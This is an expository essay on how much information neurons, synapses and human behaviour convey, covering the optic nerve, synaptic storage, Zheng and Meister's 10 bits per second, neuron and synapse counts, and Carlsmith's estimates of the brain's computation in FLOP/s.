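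Koch and colleagues then estimated how many axons of each type the guinea pig's optic nerve contains. The short-burst brisk cells, for example, make up about 6,000 of its 100,000 axons and convey about 13 bits per second each, or 78,000 in total. For the 30% of axons whose types they hadn't studied, they assumed 9 bits per second. Their total for the whole nerve was about 875,000 bits per second. The brisk cells, which most earlier studies had concentrated on, supplied only 36% of it. A human optic nerve, with about a million axons, would carry nearly 9 million bits per second at the same average rate per axon, a figure usually rounded to 10^7. Koch and colleagues compared this rate with that of an Ethernet connection.

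This number doesn't come from measurements of human cells, and the average rate per axon depends on the stimulus. In an earlier experiment, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2004) found 21 bits per second for brisk cells and 13 for the others, using a flickering pattern that contains all frequencies equally (*Efficiency of information transmission by retinal ganglion cells*). A review, *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, cites only 1.8 to 3.0 bits per second for brisk cells in rabbits shown flashing spots. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a cell has a low capacity, because the stimulus may contain little information to convey.

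Removing the retina from the animal also seems to affect bits per second less than bits per spike. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* found a median of 7.5 bits per second per cell in awake mice and 6.2 in isolated retinas. But the cells in awake mice fired much faster, at 34 Hz on average, so each spike carried only 0.3 bits, compared with 2.3 in the isolated retinas. Multiplying the isolated retina's bits per spike by the awake animal's firing rate would therefore give about 78 bits per second per cell, about ten times the measured rate.

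The larger problem is that Koch and colleagues added up the information from each cell as if none of it overlapped. They acknowledged this and offered the total as a first estimate. Two neurons that both signal whether the same light is on can carry one bit each, but together they still carry only one bit. *Design of a Neuronal Array* (Borghuis, Ratliff and colleagues, 2008) reports that ganglion cells of a single type overlap so much that three or four of them cover every point in the image. Some of what each cell conveys must therefore repeat what its neighbours convey.

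Adding up the information from individual neurons can also underestimate the total. Suppose two neurons each fire at random half the time, but always do the same thing when a light is on and opposite things when it is off. Neither neuron alone conveys anything about the light, but together they convey one bit. Researchers therefore have to measure the cells jointly, and the number of possible joint patterns doubles with each added cell. *A Comparison of the Maximum Entropy Principle Across Biological Spatial Scales* describes how researchers approach this problem with statistical models built from the correlations between pairs of cells. Even weak correlations between pairs can produce strongly collective behaviour in a large group.

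Given the overlap, 10^7 bits per second is more likely too high than too low for natural scenes. *The restless brain* gives 10^6 bits per second leaving the retina and only 10^4 reaching the input layer of the visual cortex. Figures for vision of around 10^9 bits per second refer to the light receptors, several steps before the optic nerve.

### Information stored in a synapse

A synapse can also hold information in its strength, or weight. The amount depends on how precisely the brain sets that strength. If two synapses with the same history ended up with very different strengths, their strengths would hold little information about that history.

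Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a natural test of this in the rat hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form new memories. Most excitatory synapses there sit on spines, tiny bulbs that stick out from dendrites, and spines with larger heads generally have stronger synapses. The team used electron microscope images of thin slices to reconstruct a block of tissue measuring 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre. It contained 449 synapses, and 287 spines were complete enough to measure.

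In a few places, one axon had formed two synapses on the same dendrite. Both had received the same incoming spikes, and the receiving neuron's activity had been nearly the same at both. Any difference between the two synapses is therefore noise, so these pairs serve the same purpose as repeats of a stimulus in the direct method. The team found 10 usable pairs in the block and 7 more in tissue from two other rats. The two spine heads in a pair were almost the same size. The standard deviation of their volumes was typically 8.3% of the mean, compared with 39% for spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites.

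The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many different sizes would fit into this range if an ideal observer could tell each size from the next 69% of the time, a threshold common in experiments on perception. Each size then has to be about 17% larger than the one before it, which gives

N = log 60 ÷ log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26.

The value 1.015 comes from the 69% threshold. A choice among 26 sizes amounts to log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

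Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the block with a method less sensitive to extreme values. Using only its 10 pairs, they got a typical variation of 12%. They sorted 288 spine heads by size into 24 groups that didn't overlap, each no wider than this variation. Because some sizes were more common than others, the entropy was 4.1 bits, rather than the 4.6 bits a spine's size would hold if all 24 groups were equally common. Including the full range of sizes and one very large spine from another dataset raised the older method's count from 26 sizes to 39, but the new method's only from 24 to 25.

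However, 4.1 bits is a total entropy, and Samavat and colleagues did not subtract the noise entropy from it. They set the width of a group to the median difference within pairs, so in about half the pairs the two members differ too much to fall into the same group. A spine's size must therefore hold less than 4.1 bits of information about its history. The same correction applies to the original estimate. If sizes were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a 60-fold range, and each varied randomly by 8.3%, the mutual information would be about log₂(4.09 ÷ (0.083 × 4.13)), or 3.6 bits. Here 4.09 is the natural logarithm of 60, and 4.13 is a constant from the shape of the bell curve.

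*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* used another method to compare spines from several mammals and brain regions, and also found a lower figure of 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, or 4 to 10 distinguishable sizes. For spine volume in the rat hippocampus, it gives 2.7 to 2.8 bits. The amount may also change with experience. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* applied the newer method to another part of the rat hippocampus after stimulation that strengthens synapses, and reports a lasting increase. A range of 2 to 5 bits per synapse covers these results, and the lower half seems more likely.

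These figures measure how much information a synapse can store. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses could store about 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 bits. We can't work out from that total how many bits per second the brain handles, just as we can't work out from a hard disk's capacity how fast a computer can read it.

Storing and reading this information both seem to be slow. A spike often arrives at a synapse without releasing any neurotransmitter. If p is the probability of release, a synapse has to average over (1 − p) ÷ (p × 0.083²) spikes to set its strength as precisely as Bartol and colleagues observed. With p at 0.2, that takes 581 spikes, or nearly ten minutes at 1 Hz. For the same reason, the stored strength can't be read from a single spike. Multiplying 4.7 bits by the number of synaptic events per second therefore overestimates how fast the brain reads stored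 information, because each event gives only one noisy sample of the stored value.

A brain may also be unable to retrieve everything that its synapses could hold. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting a synapse's possible states gives an upper limit, which only an observer able to inspect each synapse directly could reach. A network has to recover its memories through the firing of neurons. Synapses can also store overlapping information, so *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) derives formulas for the information in single connections, pairs and larger groups.

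### Adding up the whole brain

In *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots*, Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas (2012) estimated that the human brain processes 5.52 × 10^16 bits per second. They wanted to know how much data hypothetical medical robots would have to handle if one were placed at every synapse to report the spikes arriving there.

They divided the neurons of each brain region into three types with different firing rates, and multiplied the region's average rate by its number of synapses. This gave 4.31 × 10^15 synaptic events per second for the whole brain. They then used a curve relating a neuron's firing rate to the information in its spike train, and multiplied the result by 3.5 because earlier research had suggested that the exact shape of spikes can carry a few times as much information as their timing alone. The total is equivalent to about 13 bits per synaptic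 event.

Martins and colleagues' firing rates look much too high. For the cortex, they give 3.03 × 10^15 events per second across 1.64 × 10^14 synapses, an average of 18.5 Hz per synapse. Estimates based on the cortex's energy supply are nearer to 1 Hz.

A more basic problem is that Martins and colleagues count each spike again at every synapse it reaches. Their figures imply about 8,000 synapses per cortical neuron, so they count the information in each spike about 8,000 times. But sending copies of a letter to 8,000 people doesn't create 8,000 times as much information. If each of the cortex's 2.09 × 10^10 neurons fired once a second, and each spike carried 2 bits, counting every spike once would give about 4 × 10^10 bits per second. Their estimate for the cortex is 3.92 × 10^16, roughly a million times as much. Even the smaller number would be too high if neurons carry overlapping signals.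 If one neuron passes a message to a second, which passes it to a third, adding up their information counts the message three times.

Martins and colleagues accept that their robots might collect redundant data, which could make the total an overestimate of the brain's processing capacity. They defend counting synapses by arguing that each synapse processes the spike it receives in its own way. This is a fair reason to count synaptic events when estimating computation, but it doesn't show that each event carries 13 new bits of information. The method makes more sense as an estimate of the traffic from robots that all report separately.

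They also list earlier estimates of the brain's capacity, which range from about 10^11 to more than 10^29 bits per second. They convert several of these from FLOP/s by multiplying by 32, the number of bits in a common type of floating-point number. Those 32 bits are the space a computer needs to store one number, not the information an operation conveys, which may be zero if the result was predictable.

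Better data on firing rates and overlap could in principle produce a sound total for the information that the brain's neurons carry about a stimulus, but that total wouldn't measure the brain's computation. Processing can't add to the information that a signal carries about its source, and useful processing often discards most of it. In the H1 experiment, the screen stimulated 3,762 light receptors in the fly's eye, and each caught about 50,000 photons per second. H1, four layers of cells further on, conveyed 78 bits per second about the pattern's motion. To extract this information, the fly's visual system had to compare signals from neighbouring points over time and combine the results across the whole field of view, and the 78 bits don't show how many operations that took.

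## How much information people take in and act on

Researchers can measure a whole person's information rate much as they measure a neuron's. They choose a task, work out how many bits someone has to get right, and divide by the time it takes. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in *Neuron* in December 2024, Zheng and Meister collected such measurements from most of the past century and added their own calculations from typing, games and memory contests. They concluded that people act on about 10 bits per second, compared with the billion or so that one eye can take in.

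### Choosing and aiming

In 1952 the psychologist William Hick had people respond to lamps that lit up in random order, each with its own key. As he increased the number of lamps from two to ten, reaction times rose with the logarithm of the number. Going from two lamps to four therefore added about as much time as going from four to eight. Hick's formula was

RT = b log₂(n + 1),

where RT is the reaction time, n is the number of lamps, and the added 1 allows for the possibility that none lights up. In 1953 Ray Hyman repeated the experiment with the choices measured in bits and found a straight line:

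RT = a + bH.

Here H is the entropy of the choice, b is the additional time per bit, and a is the response time when there is no choice to make.

Suppose people take 0.4 seconds to respond with two equally likely lamps (1 bit) and 0.8 seconds with eight (3 bits). The two additional bits add 0.4 seconds, so b is 0.2 seconds per bit and the rate is 1 ÷ b, or 5 bits per second. Zheng and Meister give about the same rate for these experiments.

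The slope leaves out the fixed delay, which is 0.2 seconds in this example. Dividing the total information by the total time gives only 2.5 bits per second with two lamps and 3.75 with eight. The slope can also overstate people's speed. If practice made someone as quick with eight lamps as with two, b would be zero and the calculated rate would be infinite, though each response would still take a fraction of a second.

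Paul Fitts applied the same idea to movement in 1954. People moved a hand as fast as they could between targets, and he gave each movement an index of difficulty,

ID = log₂(2A ÷ W),

where A is the distance to the target and W is its width. The time a movement takes is roughly a + b × ID, and *Interactive Inference* (2025) describes b as the average time per bit of difficulty. For example, a target 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away has an index of log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Someone who reaches it in 0.4 seconds achieves 10 bits per second. Fitts's practised subjects managed 10 to 12 in all four of his tasks, in bursts of about 20 seconds.

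The index treats aiming as a choice among 2A ÷ W places where the hand could land. This is an analogy, not a measured entropy, and other versions of the index give different results. One common alternative, log₂(A ÷ W + 1), gives 3.2 bits for the same movement, or 7.9 bits per second.

This rate also depends on how failures are counted. *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (2026), which compares ways of controlling a device with muscle signals, reports three versions. One uses only the targets people reached, another bases the index on where their movements ended, and a third counts each failure as taking the full eight seconds allowed. If someone reaches three 3-bit targets in a second each and fails to reach a fourth, the first version gives 3 bits per second and the third gives 2.3.

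### Typing, cubes and cards

An advanced typist copies about 120 words per minute. At five characters per word, that is 10 characters per second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27, or 4.8 bits, and the typist would convey 48 bits per second. But English is very predictable. A reader who sees "the next let" can guess the following letters, so they carry almost no information. Shannon estimated the entropy of English at about 1 bit per character, which gives

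2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when typing random letters. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that there are about 1,000 different strings of letters a typist could produce in the next second, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10 bits. Most people are slower than this. In the study behind the typing speed, 168,000 volunteers averaged 51 words per minute (The New York Times, 2024), or about 4 bits per second by the same calculation.

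Fingers might be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister looked for a task that separates perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A standard cube has 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements (the preprint has 10^16, apparently a misprint), and log₂ of that number is about 65 bits. When Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds, he spent about 5.5 of them inspecting the cube. His rate of perception was therefore

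65 bits ÷ 5.5 seconds ≈ 11.8 bits per second.

Cherry spent slightly longer solving the cube than inspecting it. If hands were much slower than perception, solving should have taken nearly all the time. The calculation treats every scramble as equally hard, but a record probably comes from an easy one, so 11.8 bits per second may be somewhat high.

The cuber also has to memorise what he sees, and this might limit the rate more than perception does. Zheng and Meister therefore compared tasks with longer delays. In one memory contest, competitors study a shuffled deck of cards for as long as they like but can't begin to recall it until five minutes after they first see it. A deck has 52! possible orders, so its order contains about 226 bits of information, and the 2018 record holder studied it for 12.74 seconds. That is 17.7 bits per second, so having to remember for longer doesn't seem to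 lower the rate.

| Task | What the calculation counts | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Responding to lamps | Choices among 2 to 10 lamps | about 5 |
| Tetris, top players | Where each piece lands | about 7 |
| StarCraft, professionals | Key presses, at 1 bit each | 10 |
| Typing English | 10 characters per second, at 1 bit each | 10 |
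| Aimed movements | Fitts's index of difficulty | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words per minute | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 characters per second, at 1 bit each | 28–45 |
| Recognising drawings | Names from a list of 1,000 | 30–50 |
| Speaking, 17 languages | Syllables | 39 |

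The highest rates are about ten times the lowest, so "10 bits per second" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister think many of the numbers are reliable only to within a factor of two.

The Tetris figure looks like a mistake. A piece can land in at most 36 ways (4 orientations times 9 positions), which is 5.2 bits. The best players place three or four pieces per second, so the rate should be 16 to 21 bits per second if all placements are equally likely. Zheng and Meister seem to have multiplied 36 by the number of pieces before taking the logarithm. The figure for StarCraft, a strategy game, rises to 16.7 bits per second at the height of a battle, when the fastest players perform 1,000 actions per minute.

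The rate for recognising drawings comes from a 1956 experiment in which people saw 16 drawings at once for half a second. Most could name two of them. If each name is a choice among 1,000 nouns, two names carry 20 bits, which over half a second is 40 bits per second. However, people can keep processing a picture after it disappears. If naming the objects took a full second, the rate would be 20 bits per second.

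### Why speech seems faster

Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, estimated the information rate of speech in 17 languages by multiplying the average information per syllable by the number of syllables per second. Languages with less informative syllables tend to be spoken faster, so the rates were all fairly close to 39 bits per second. For example, 5 bits per syllable at 8 syllables per second gives the same rate as 8 bits per syllable at 5 per second.

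This is about three times the rate for listening in the table, mainly because the two calculations treat predictability differently. Coupé and colleagues took account of how well one syllable predicts the next, but a listener can also use the rest of the sentence, the topic and the rules of grammar. Shannon's figure of 1 bit per character includes much more of this context. According to Zheng and Meister, Coupé and colleagues acknowledged that the true information rate is lower than 39 bits per second. The pace also differs, since 160 words per minute is a recommended speed for narrating lessons, and people can talk and follow speech faster than that.

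The two methods would probably agree much better if both used the same context. Neither measures what a speaker conveys by tone of voice, which can completely change a sentence's meaning.

### A ratio of a hundred million

The sensory side of the comparison comes from the cones, the light receptors that people use for most daytime vision. Each cone responds to light with a smoothly varying voltage instead of spikes. The voltage has a range of about 100 millivolts and random noise of about 1 millivolt, and it can change about 20 times per second. For a channel of this kind, the largest possible information rate is the bandwidth times log₂ of the ratio of signal power to noise power. Power goes with the square of voltage, so the ratio is about 100², and

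20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits per second.

The roughly 6 million cones in one eye take in a total of 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to 10^9, divide it by 10 bits per second, and call the resulting ratio of 10^8 the sifting number. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, a press article about the work, quotes Meister as saying that the senses take in a trillion bits, a thousand times the figure in the paper.

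The ratio compares a capacity with an actual rate. The cones could take in 10^9 bits per second only if the light reaching each one changed rapidly and independently, which doesn't happen in natural scenes because neighbouring points usually have similar brightness and colour. The 10 bits per second is what people achieve on real tasks. Zheng and Meister recognise this difference, but point out that expert typists and record holders are working near their own capacity.

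This answers only part of the objection. A typist's capacity is for conveying the text, but most of what the cones can convey is unrelated to the text. The ratio is also smaller at later stages of the visual pathway. Zheng and Meister estimate the optic nerve's capacity at no more than 10^8 bits per second, based on a million axons firing at 50 Hz with 2 bits per spike. Koch and colleagues used more natural films and estimated about 10^7 bits per second, which would reduce the ratio to a million.

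A million is still a very large factor, but any system that recognises things will have a large ratio of input to output, so a large ratio is not mysterious in itself. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, an image-recognition program that reduces a picture of 1.2 million bits to about 10.

### Vivid scenes and unconscious learning

Zheng and Meister think many people are under an illusion when they feel that they see much more than 10 bits per second could describe. Vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, but people rarely notice because they can look directly at anything they want to see in detail. Zheng and Meister suggest testing this by asking guests at a dinner party to close their eyes and describe the scene.

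Zheng and Meister also doubt stories of photographic memory. One artist draws whole cities after seeing them from a helicopter. Even if he remembered 1,000 buildings from a 45-minute flight, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits per second. A 1970 experiment suggested a rate near 100 bits per second. Its one subject seemed to remember images of 10,000 random dots after studying each image for two minutes. Zheng and Meister know of no later study that supports this result.

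But people might also learn from what they see without being able to report it. Zheng and Meister consider kittens raised among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw only lines within about 20 degrees of vertical, a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning that range takes log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits, however many months the kittens spend among the stripes.

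The kitten example seems too narrow to settle the matter. Two bits describe one simple fact about the kittens' surroundings, while a child learns to recognise thousands of faces, objects and words. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire about 3 × 10^10 bits, or 4 gigabytes. They estimate that the brain's synapses could hold 10,000 times as much. But 4 gigabytes is a limit on learning only if no information enters the brain by a faster route, and the objection is that some might.

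### Posture and skilled movement

Standing, walking and recovering from a stumble also require information, but the table doesn't include it. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that including it would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. He later co-wrote a response in *Nature Neuroscience* with Andrew Pruszynski.

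Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, illustrates how large the difference could be. Take 14 major groups of joints, let each be in one of 10 positions, and record them 10 times per second. Describing the body's posture then takes

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

This figure is almost certainly too high for those joints and positions. Joints move together, and a person's posture usually resembles what it was a tenth of a second earlier, so most of the 465 bits are predictable. Some of the rest are noise that doesn't affect whether the person stays upright.

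Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system in a desired state, instead gives the minimum information needed to do so. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) derives such minimums and compares them with the older data rate theorem, which applies to systems that are unstable without control. In the simplest case, if a small error grows at a rate λ, the controller needs at least λ ÷ ln 2 bits per second to stop it. A standing body tips over roughly like an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is one metre above the ground, λ is about 3.1 per second, so preventing a fall forwards or backwards takes at least 4.5 bits per second.

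Standing still takes more information than this minimum, and walking requires controlling many joints. Posture could therefore easily use more information than typing, but these rough calculations don't show whether it uses twice or fifty times as much.

Zheng and Meister deliberately exclude such movements. The entropy of behaviour, like that of spikes, depends on how finely it is measured, and scratching a toe gives no basis for choosing between centimetres and thousandths of a millimetre. They argue that a task determines which differences matter. In typing, for example, pressing a different key counts as a different action, but holding the same key for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not.

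A task makes the rate measurable, but the measurement covers only the abilities the task tests. Having a typist copy a text doesn't show whether they could also control the force of each keystroke, as a pianist must. If a pianist playing ten notes per second could choose freely among four levels of loudness for each note, the loudness would carry up to 20 bits per second that a rate based only on the choice of notes would leave out.

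Jiang (2026) suggests in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the measure captures high-level choices. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides only a few times per second which face to turn or which practised sequence to use. Each turn also requires precise finger control and corrections from touch and sight, but these all serve the same choice, so they add nothing to the measured rate. On this reading, Sauerbrei can be right about the body while Zheng and Meister are right about deliberate choices.

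Whether people have faster thoughts that they can't express is harder to test. Zheng and Meister predict that a direct connection between brain and computer would carry no more than about 10 bits per second of deliberate communication. Jiang considers the speed of any internal stream of thought an open empirical question, since the existing measurements all depend on people acting through their bodies. The implants that Zheng and Meister cite are too slow to test their prediction, which would require an implant faster than ordinary speech. One from 2021 turned imagined handwriting into 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and one from 2023 turned attempted speech into 62 words per minute, about half the typist's rate.

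### Small outputs and large computations

A single neuron in the cortex can convey about as many bits per second as the measured behaviour of a whole person. The same contrast seems to exist in flies. Zheng and Meister reanalysed measurements of how a tethered fly tries to turn when its surroundings rotate, and found a rate of 0.62 bits per second. A fly in free flight controls more than one kind of turn, so its total rate is probably higher. Strong and colleagues found that a fly's H1 neuron alone conveyed 78 bits per second about motion.

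Zheng and Meister point out that simple choices don't seem to require many neurons, which raises the question of why the brain needs so many. One simulated circuit of just 2,000 neurons reproduces many features of monkeys' decisions, and the image-recognition network AlexNet uses 650,000 artificial neurons. The human prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning and decisions, has room for as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies have. Yet people can follow only one conversation at a party, and chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel.

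Each of these small models does one job, but a person can switch from reading to arithmetic to making tea. Making tea alone involves 45 short subtasks. Zheng and Meister suggest that much of the brain may be occupied with setting up and directing such tasks, though they call the idea speculative. The brain also has to keep ready the skills and knowledge it isn't using. None of this adds to the bits per second an experimenter measures in any one task.

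Difficult decisions show especially clearly that the rate at which people convey information doesn't measure how much they think. A chess player who chooses among 32 equally likely legal moves conveys 5 bits. If the choice takes three minutes of thought, the rate is less than 0.03 bits per second. A player who picks a move at random in one second conveys 5 bits per second, 180 times the rate, with almost no thought.

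An information rate measured from people's behaviour can show how fast a connection a machine would need to report its decisions as quickly as a person does. An ordinary telephone line is more than fast enough for typing or conversation. But the rate places no upper limit on the computation needed to make those decisions.

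## Estimates from counting synapses and spikes

Most people who estimate how much computation the brain does start by multiplying three numbers: how many synapses it has, how often a spike arrives at each one, and how many arithmetic operations a computer needs to reproduce the effect of that spike. Neuroscientists have measured the first two, though less precisely than people often suppose. The third depends on which details of a synapse matter, which nobody knows yet.

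### How many neurons there are

For years, neuroscientists said that the brain had 100 billion neurons, but nobody could name the study that counted them. In BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?*, Suzana Herculano-Houzel calls the figure hearsay, because everybody thought somebody else had worked it out. Earlier estimates ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981.

Neurons are packed more tightly in some parts of the brain than in others, so estimates from a few slices can be badly wrong. Herculano-Houzel avoided this problem by dissolving the brain's cells into what she calls soup, leaving their nuclei intact. Each cell has one nucleus, and stirring spreads the nuclei evenly, so the total can be estimated from a small sample. A stain for NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most types of neuron, then shows which nuclei came from neurons.

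In 2009, Frederico Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues used this method on the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. They found an average of 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. The standard deviation describes how much the four brains differed from one another, not how far their average might be from the average for all men.

Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that second uncertainty. With only four brains, the 95% confidence interval is

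86.1 ± 3.182 × (8.1 ÷ √4) ≈ 86 ± 13 billion,

or 73 to 99 billion. The 3.182 is the standard statistical multiplier for a sample of four. Goriely also found a second study that used the same method, on five women aged 71 to 84. Their average was 67.3 billion, with a confidence interval of 61.5 to 73.1 billion, which barely touches the first.

It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. The women's brains were lighter, and scaling their count up to the men's average brain weight would raise it to 78.6 billion. But among the five women, heavier brains did not have more neurons, and the second-lightest brain had the most. The women were also older, though neuroscientists now think that healthy people lose few cortical neurons as they age. The laboratories may have made different errors in preparing the tissue.

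The second study came from the group of Roberto Lent, who had helped to develop the method. In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, Lent (2025) nevertheless defended the higher figure and replied to criticism of the small samples. Goriely's statistical point seems right, since nine brains from two groups that disagree can't fix the average to within a few billion. This uncertainty hardly matters for estimates of computation, because the ends of the two intervals, 61 and 99 billion, differ by less than a factor of two, and the other inputs are far less certain.

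### How many synapses there are

Synapses are harder to count. They are 200 to 500 billionths of a metre across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them, and they start to decay soon after death. Researchers count the synapses in small samples of tissue and multiply the density by the volume of the region. If a cubic millimetre of cortex contained 300 million synapses, for example, a cortex of 450,000 cubic millimetres would have about 1.4 × 10^14. Any percentage error in the sample density produces the same percentage error in the total.

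*Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives an average of about 7,000 synapses per cortical neuron and a total of 1.5 × 10^14, which implies about 21 billion cortical neurons. But *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and in each study some people had at least twice as many as others. At 7,000 synapses per neuron, these averages would give 0.7 to 1.5 × 10^14 synapses in the cortex.

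Most authors estimate the number of synapses in the whole brain by multiplying the number of neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which gives roughly 10^14 to 10^15. Applying the cortical figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron to all 86 billion neurons would give 6 × 10^14, but this is probably too high because the cerebellum's many granule cells have comparatively few synapses each.

People can also count the same synapses twice. Every synapse joins a sending neuron to a receiving one. If "synapses per neuron" includes both the synapses where a neuron sends signals and those where it receives them, multiplying by the number of neurons counts each synapse twice. *On human nanoscale synaptome* therefore halves the product. Halving is correct when the count includes both kinds, but not when it includes only incoming synapses. Sources often don't specify which they mean, so estimates can easily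 be off by a factor of two.

### From counts to operations

A synapse receives spikes at the firing rate of the neuron whose axon ends there. The formula is therefore

operations per second = synapses × average firing rate × operations per synaptic event.

Carlsmith used 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, an average rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz, and 1 to 100 FLOPs per event. With the low values, the result is

10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s,

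and with the high values it is

10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith calls this a mechanistic estimate because it is based on how much computation would be sufficient to model the brain's parts closely enough to do what the brain does. The operations per event contribute a factor of 100 to the range, and the number of synapses and the firing rate each contribute a factor of ten.

Carlsmith chose low firing rates mainly because the brain's energy supply is limited. The experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10 Hz, and he accepted that 10 Hz was possible, which would raise the top of his computing estimate to 10^18 FLOP/s. Lennie's energy-based estimate of 0.16 Hz for the cortex is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range of firing rates. The 0.94 Hz that Lennie got by deliberately underestimating the energy each spike uses is near the top, and Yu and colleagues' later figure of about 1.2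 Hz is slightly above it. At 0.16 Hz, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^13 to 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and at 1 Hz it gives 10^14 to 10^17.

Another problem is that multiplying the average firing rate by the average number of synapses gives too low a total if the busiest neurons have the most synapses. Suppose one neuron fires at 10 Hz and has 10,000 outgoing synapses, while another fires at 0.1 Hz and has 1,000. Together they cause 100,100 synaptic events per second, but multiplying their 11,000 synapses by their average rate of 5.05 Hz gives only 55,550. An error of this size is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it could be larger if a few neurons produce most of the spikes.

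### What one synaptic event is worth

The low value, one FLOP per event, is based on representing a synapse as a single number, its weight. When a spike arrives, the computer adds this weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. It doesn't have to multiply, because a spike either occurs or doesn't.

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, usually need two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per connection. The program multiplies the sending neuron's output by a weight, then adds the result to a total. This output can take many values, and researchers often compare it to a firing rate, which a real neuron needs several spikes to convey. If that comparison is right, the two operations cover several spikes, and each spike corresponds to fewer than two FLOPs.

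The addition doesn't have to be very precise. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be adequate, citing an estimate that a neuron's voltage has 6 to 7 bits of resolution and Bartol and colleagues' estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse. The operations in his lowest estimate are therefore much simpler than those on standard 32-bit numbers.

Real synapses are more complicated than this. The chance that a spike releases any neurotransmitter ranges from under 10% at some synapses to over 90% at others. A computer can imitate this with little computation by drawing a random number. It might not need to imitate the randomness at all if synapses are unreliable only because reliable ones would take the brain more resources to build. But the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that the brain might control this randomness in more complex ways.

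A spike also affects the receiving neuron over several milliseconds, as channels open and then close, so two spikes that arrive close together add up differently from two that arrive far apart. In a 2010 estimate, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs per event for a response lasting 20 milliseconds. That would be two operations per millisecond, though Carlsmith wasn't sure exactly what Sarpeshkar had in mind.

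Forty FLOPs per event may be more than necessary. If a neuron's synapses of one type all have responses of the same shape, a program can keep a single running total for them. Each spike adds its synapse's weight to the total, which decays over time. The program calculates the decay once per neuron instead of once per synapse, so each event still takes about one addition. This shortcut fails if the shape differs from synapse to synapse or depends on what is happening nearby on the dendrite. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought a model could summarise these responses simply or leave them out.

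Carlsmith's upper value of 100 FLOPs is a judgment rather than a measured value. He chose it to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave room for details he might have missed.

### Learning and other signals

The formula so far assumes that weights never change. A brain that couldn't learn would fail at many tasks, so Carlsmith also had to estimate the computation needed for learning.

Some changes to synapses are too rare to add much to the estimate. In adult mice, 3–5% of the spines that carry synapses disappear and form over two weeks. If 5% of 10^15 human synapses changed in that time, that would be about 40 million changes per second, compared with at least 10^14 synaptic events per second. Even at a million FLOPs per change, these changes would require only about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

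Other changes happen much faster. Some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fires first, even when they fire only a few milliseconds apart. Even a synapse whose strength rarely changes may have to track every spike between changes.

Carlsmith therefore looked at how much computation various models of learning require. Hebbian rules, which change a synapse's weight according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial networks, takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network. A more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several interacting variables, some fast and some slow, so that new learning doesn't quickly overwrite old memories. Carlsmith guessed that this takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a single weight. He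 concluded that 1 to 100 FLOPs per event would probably cover learning too.

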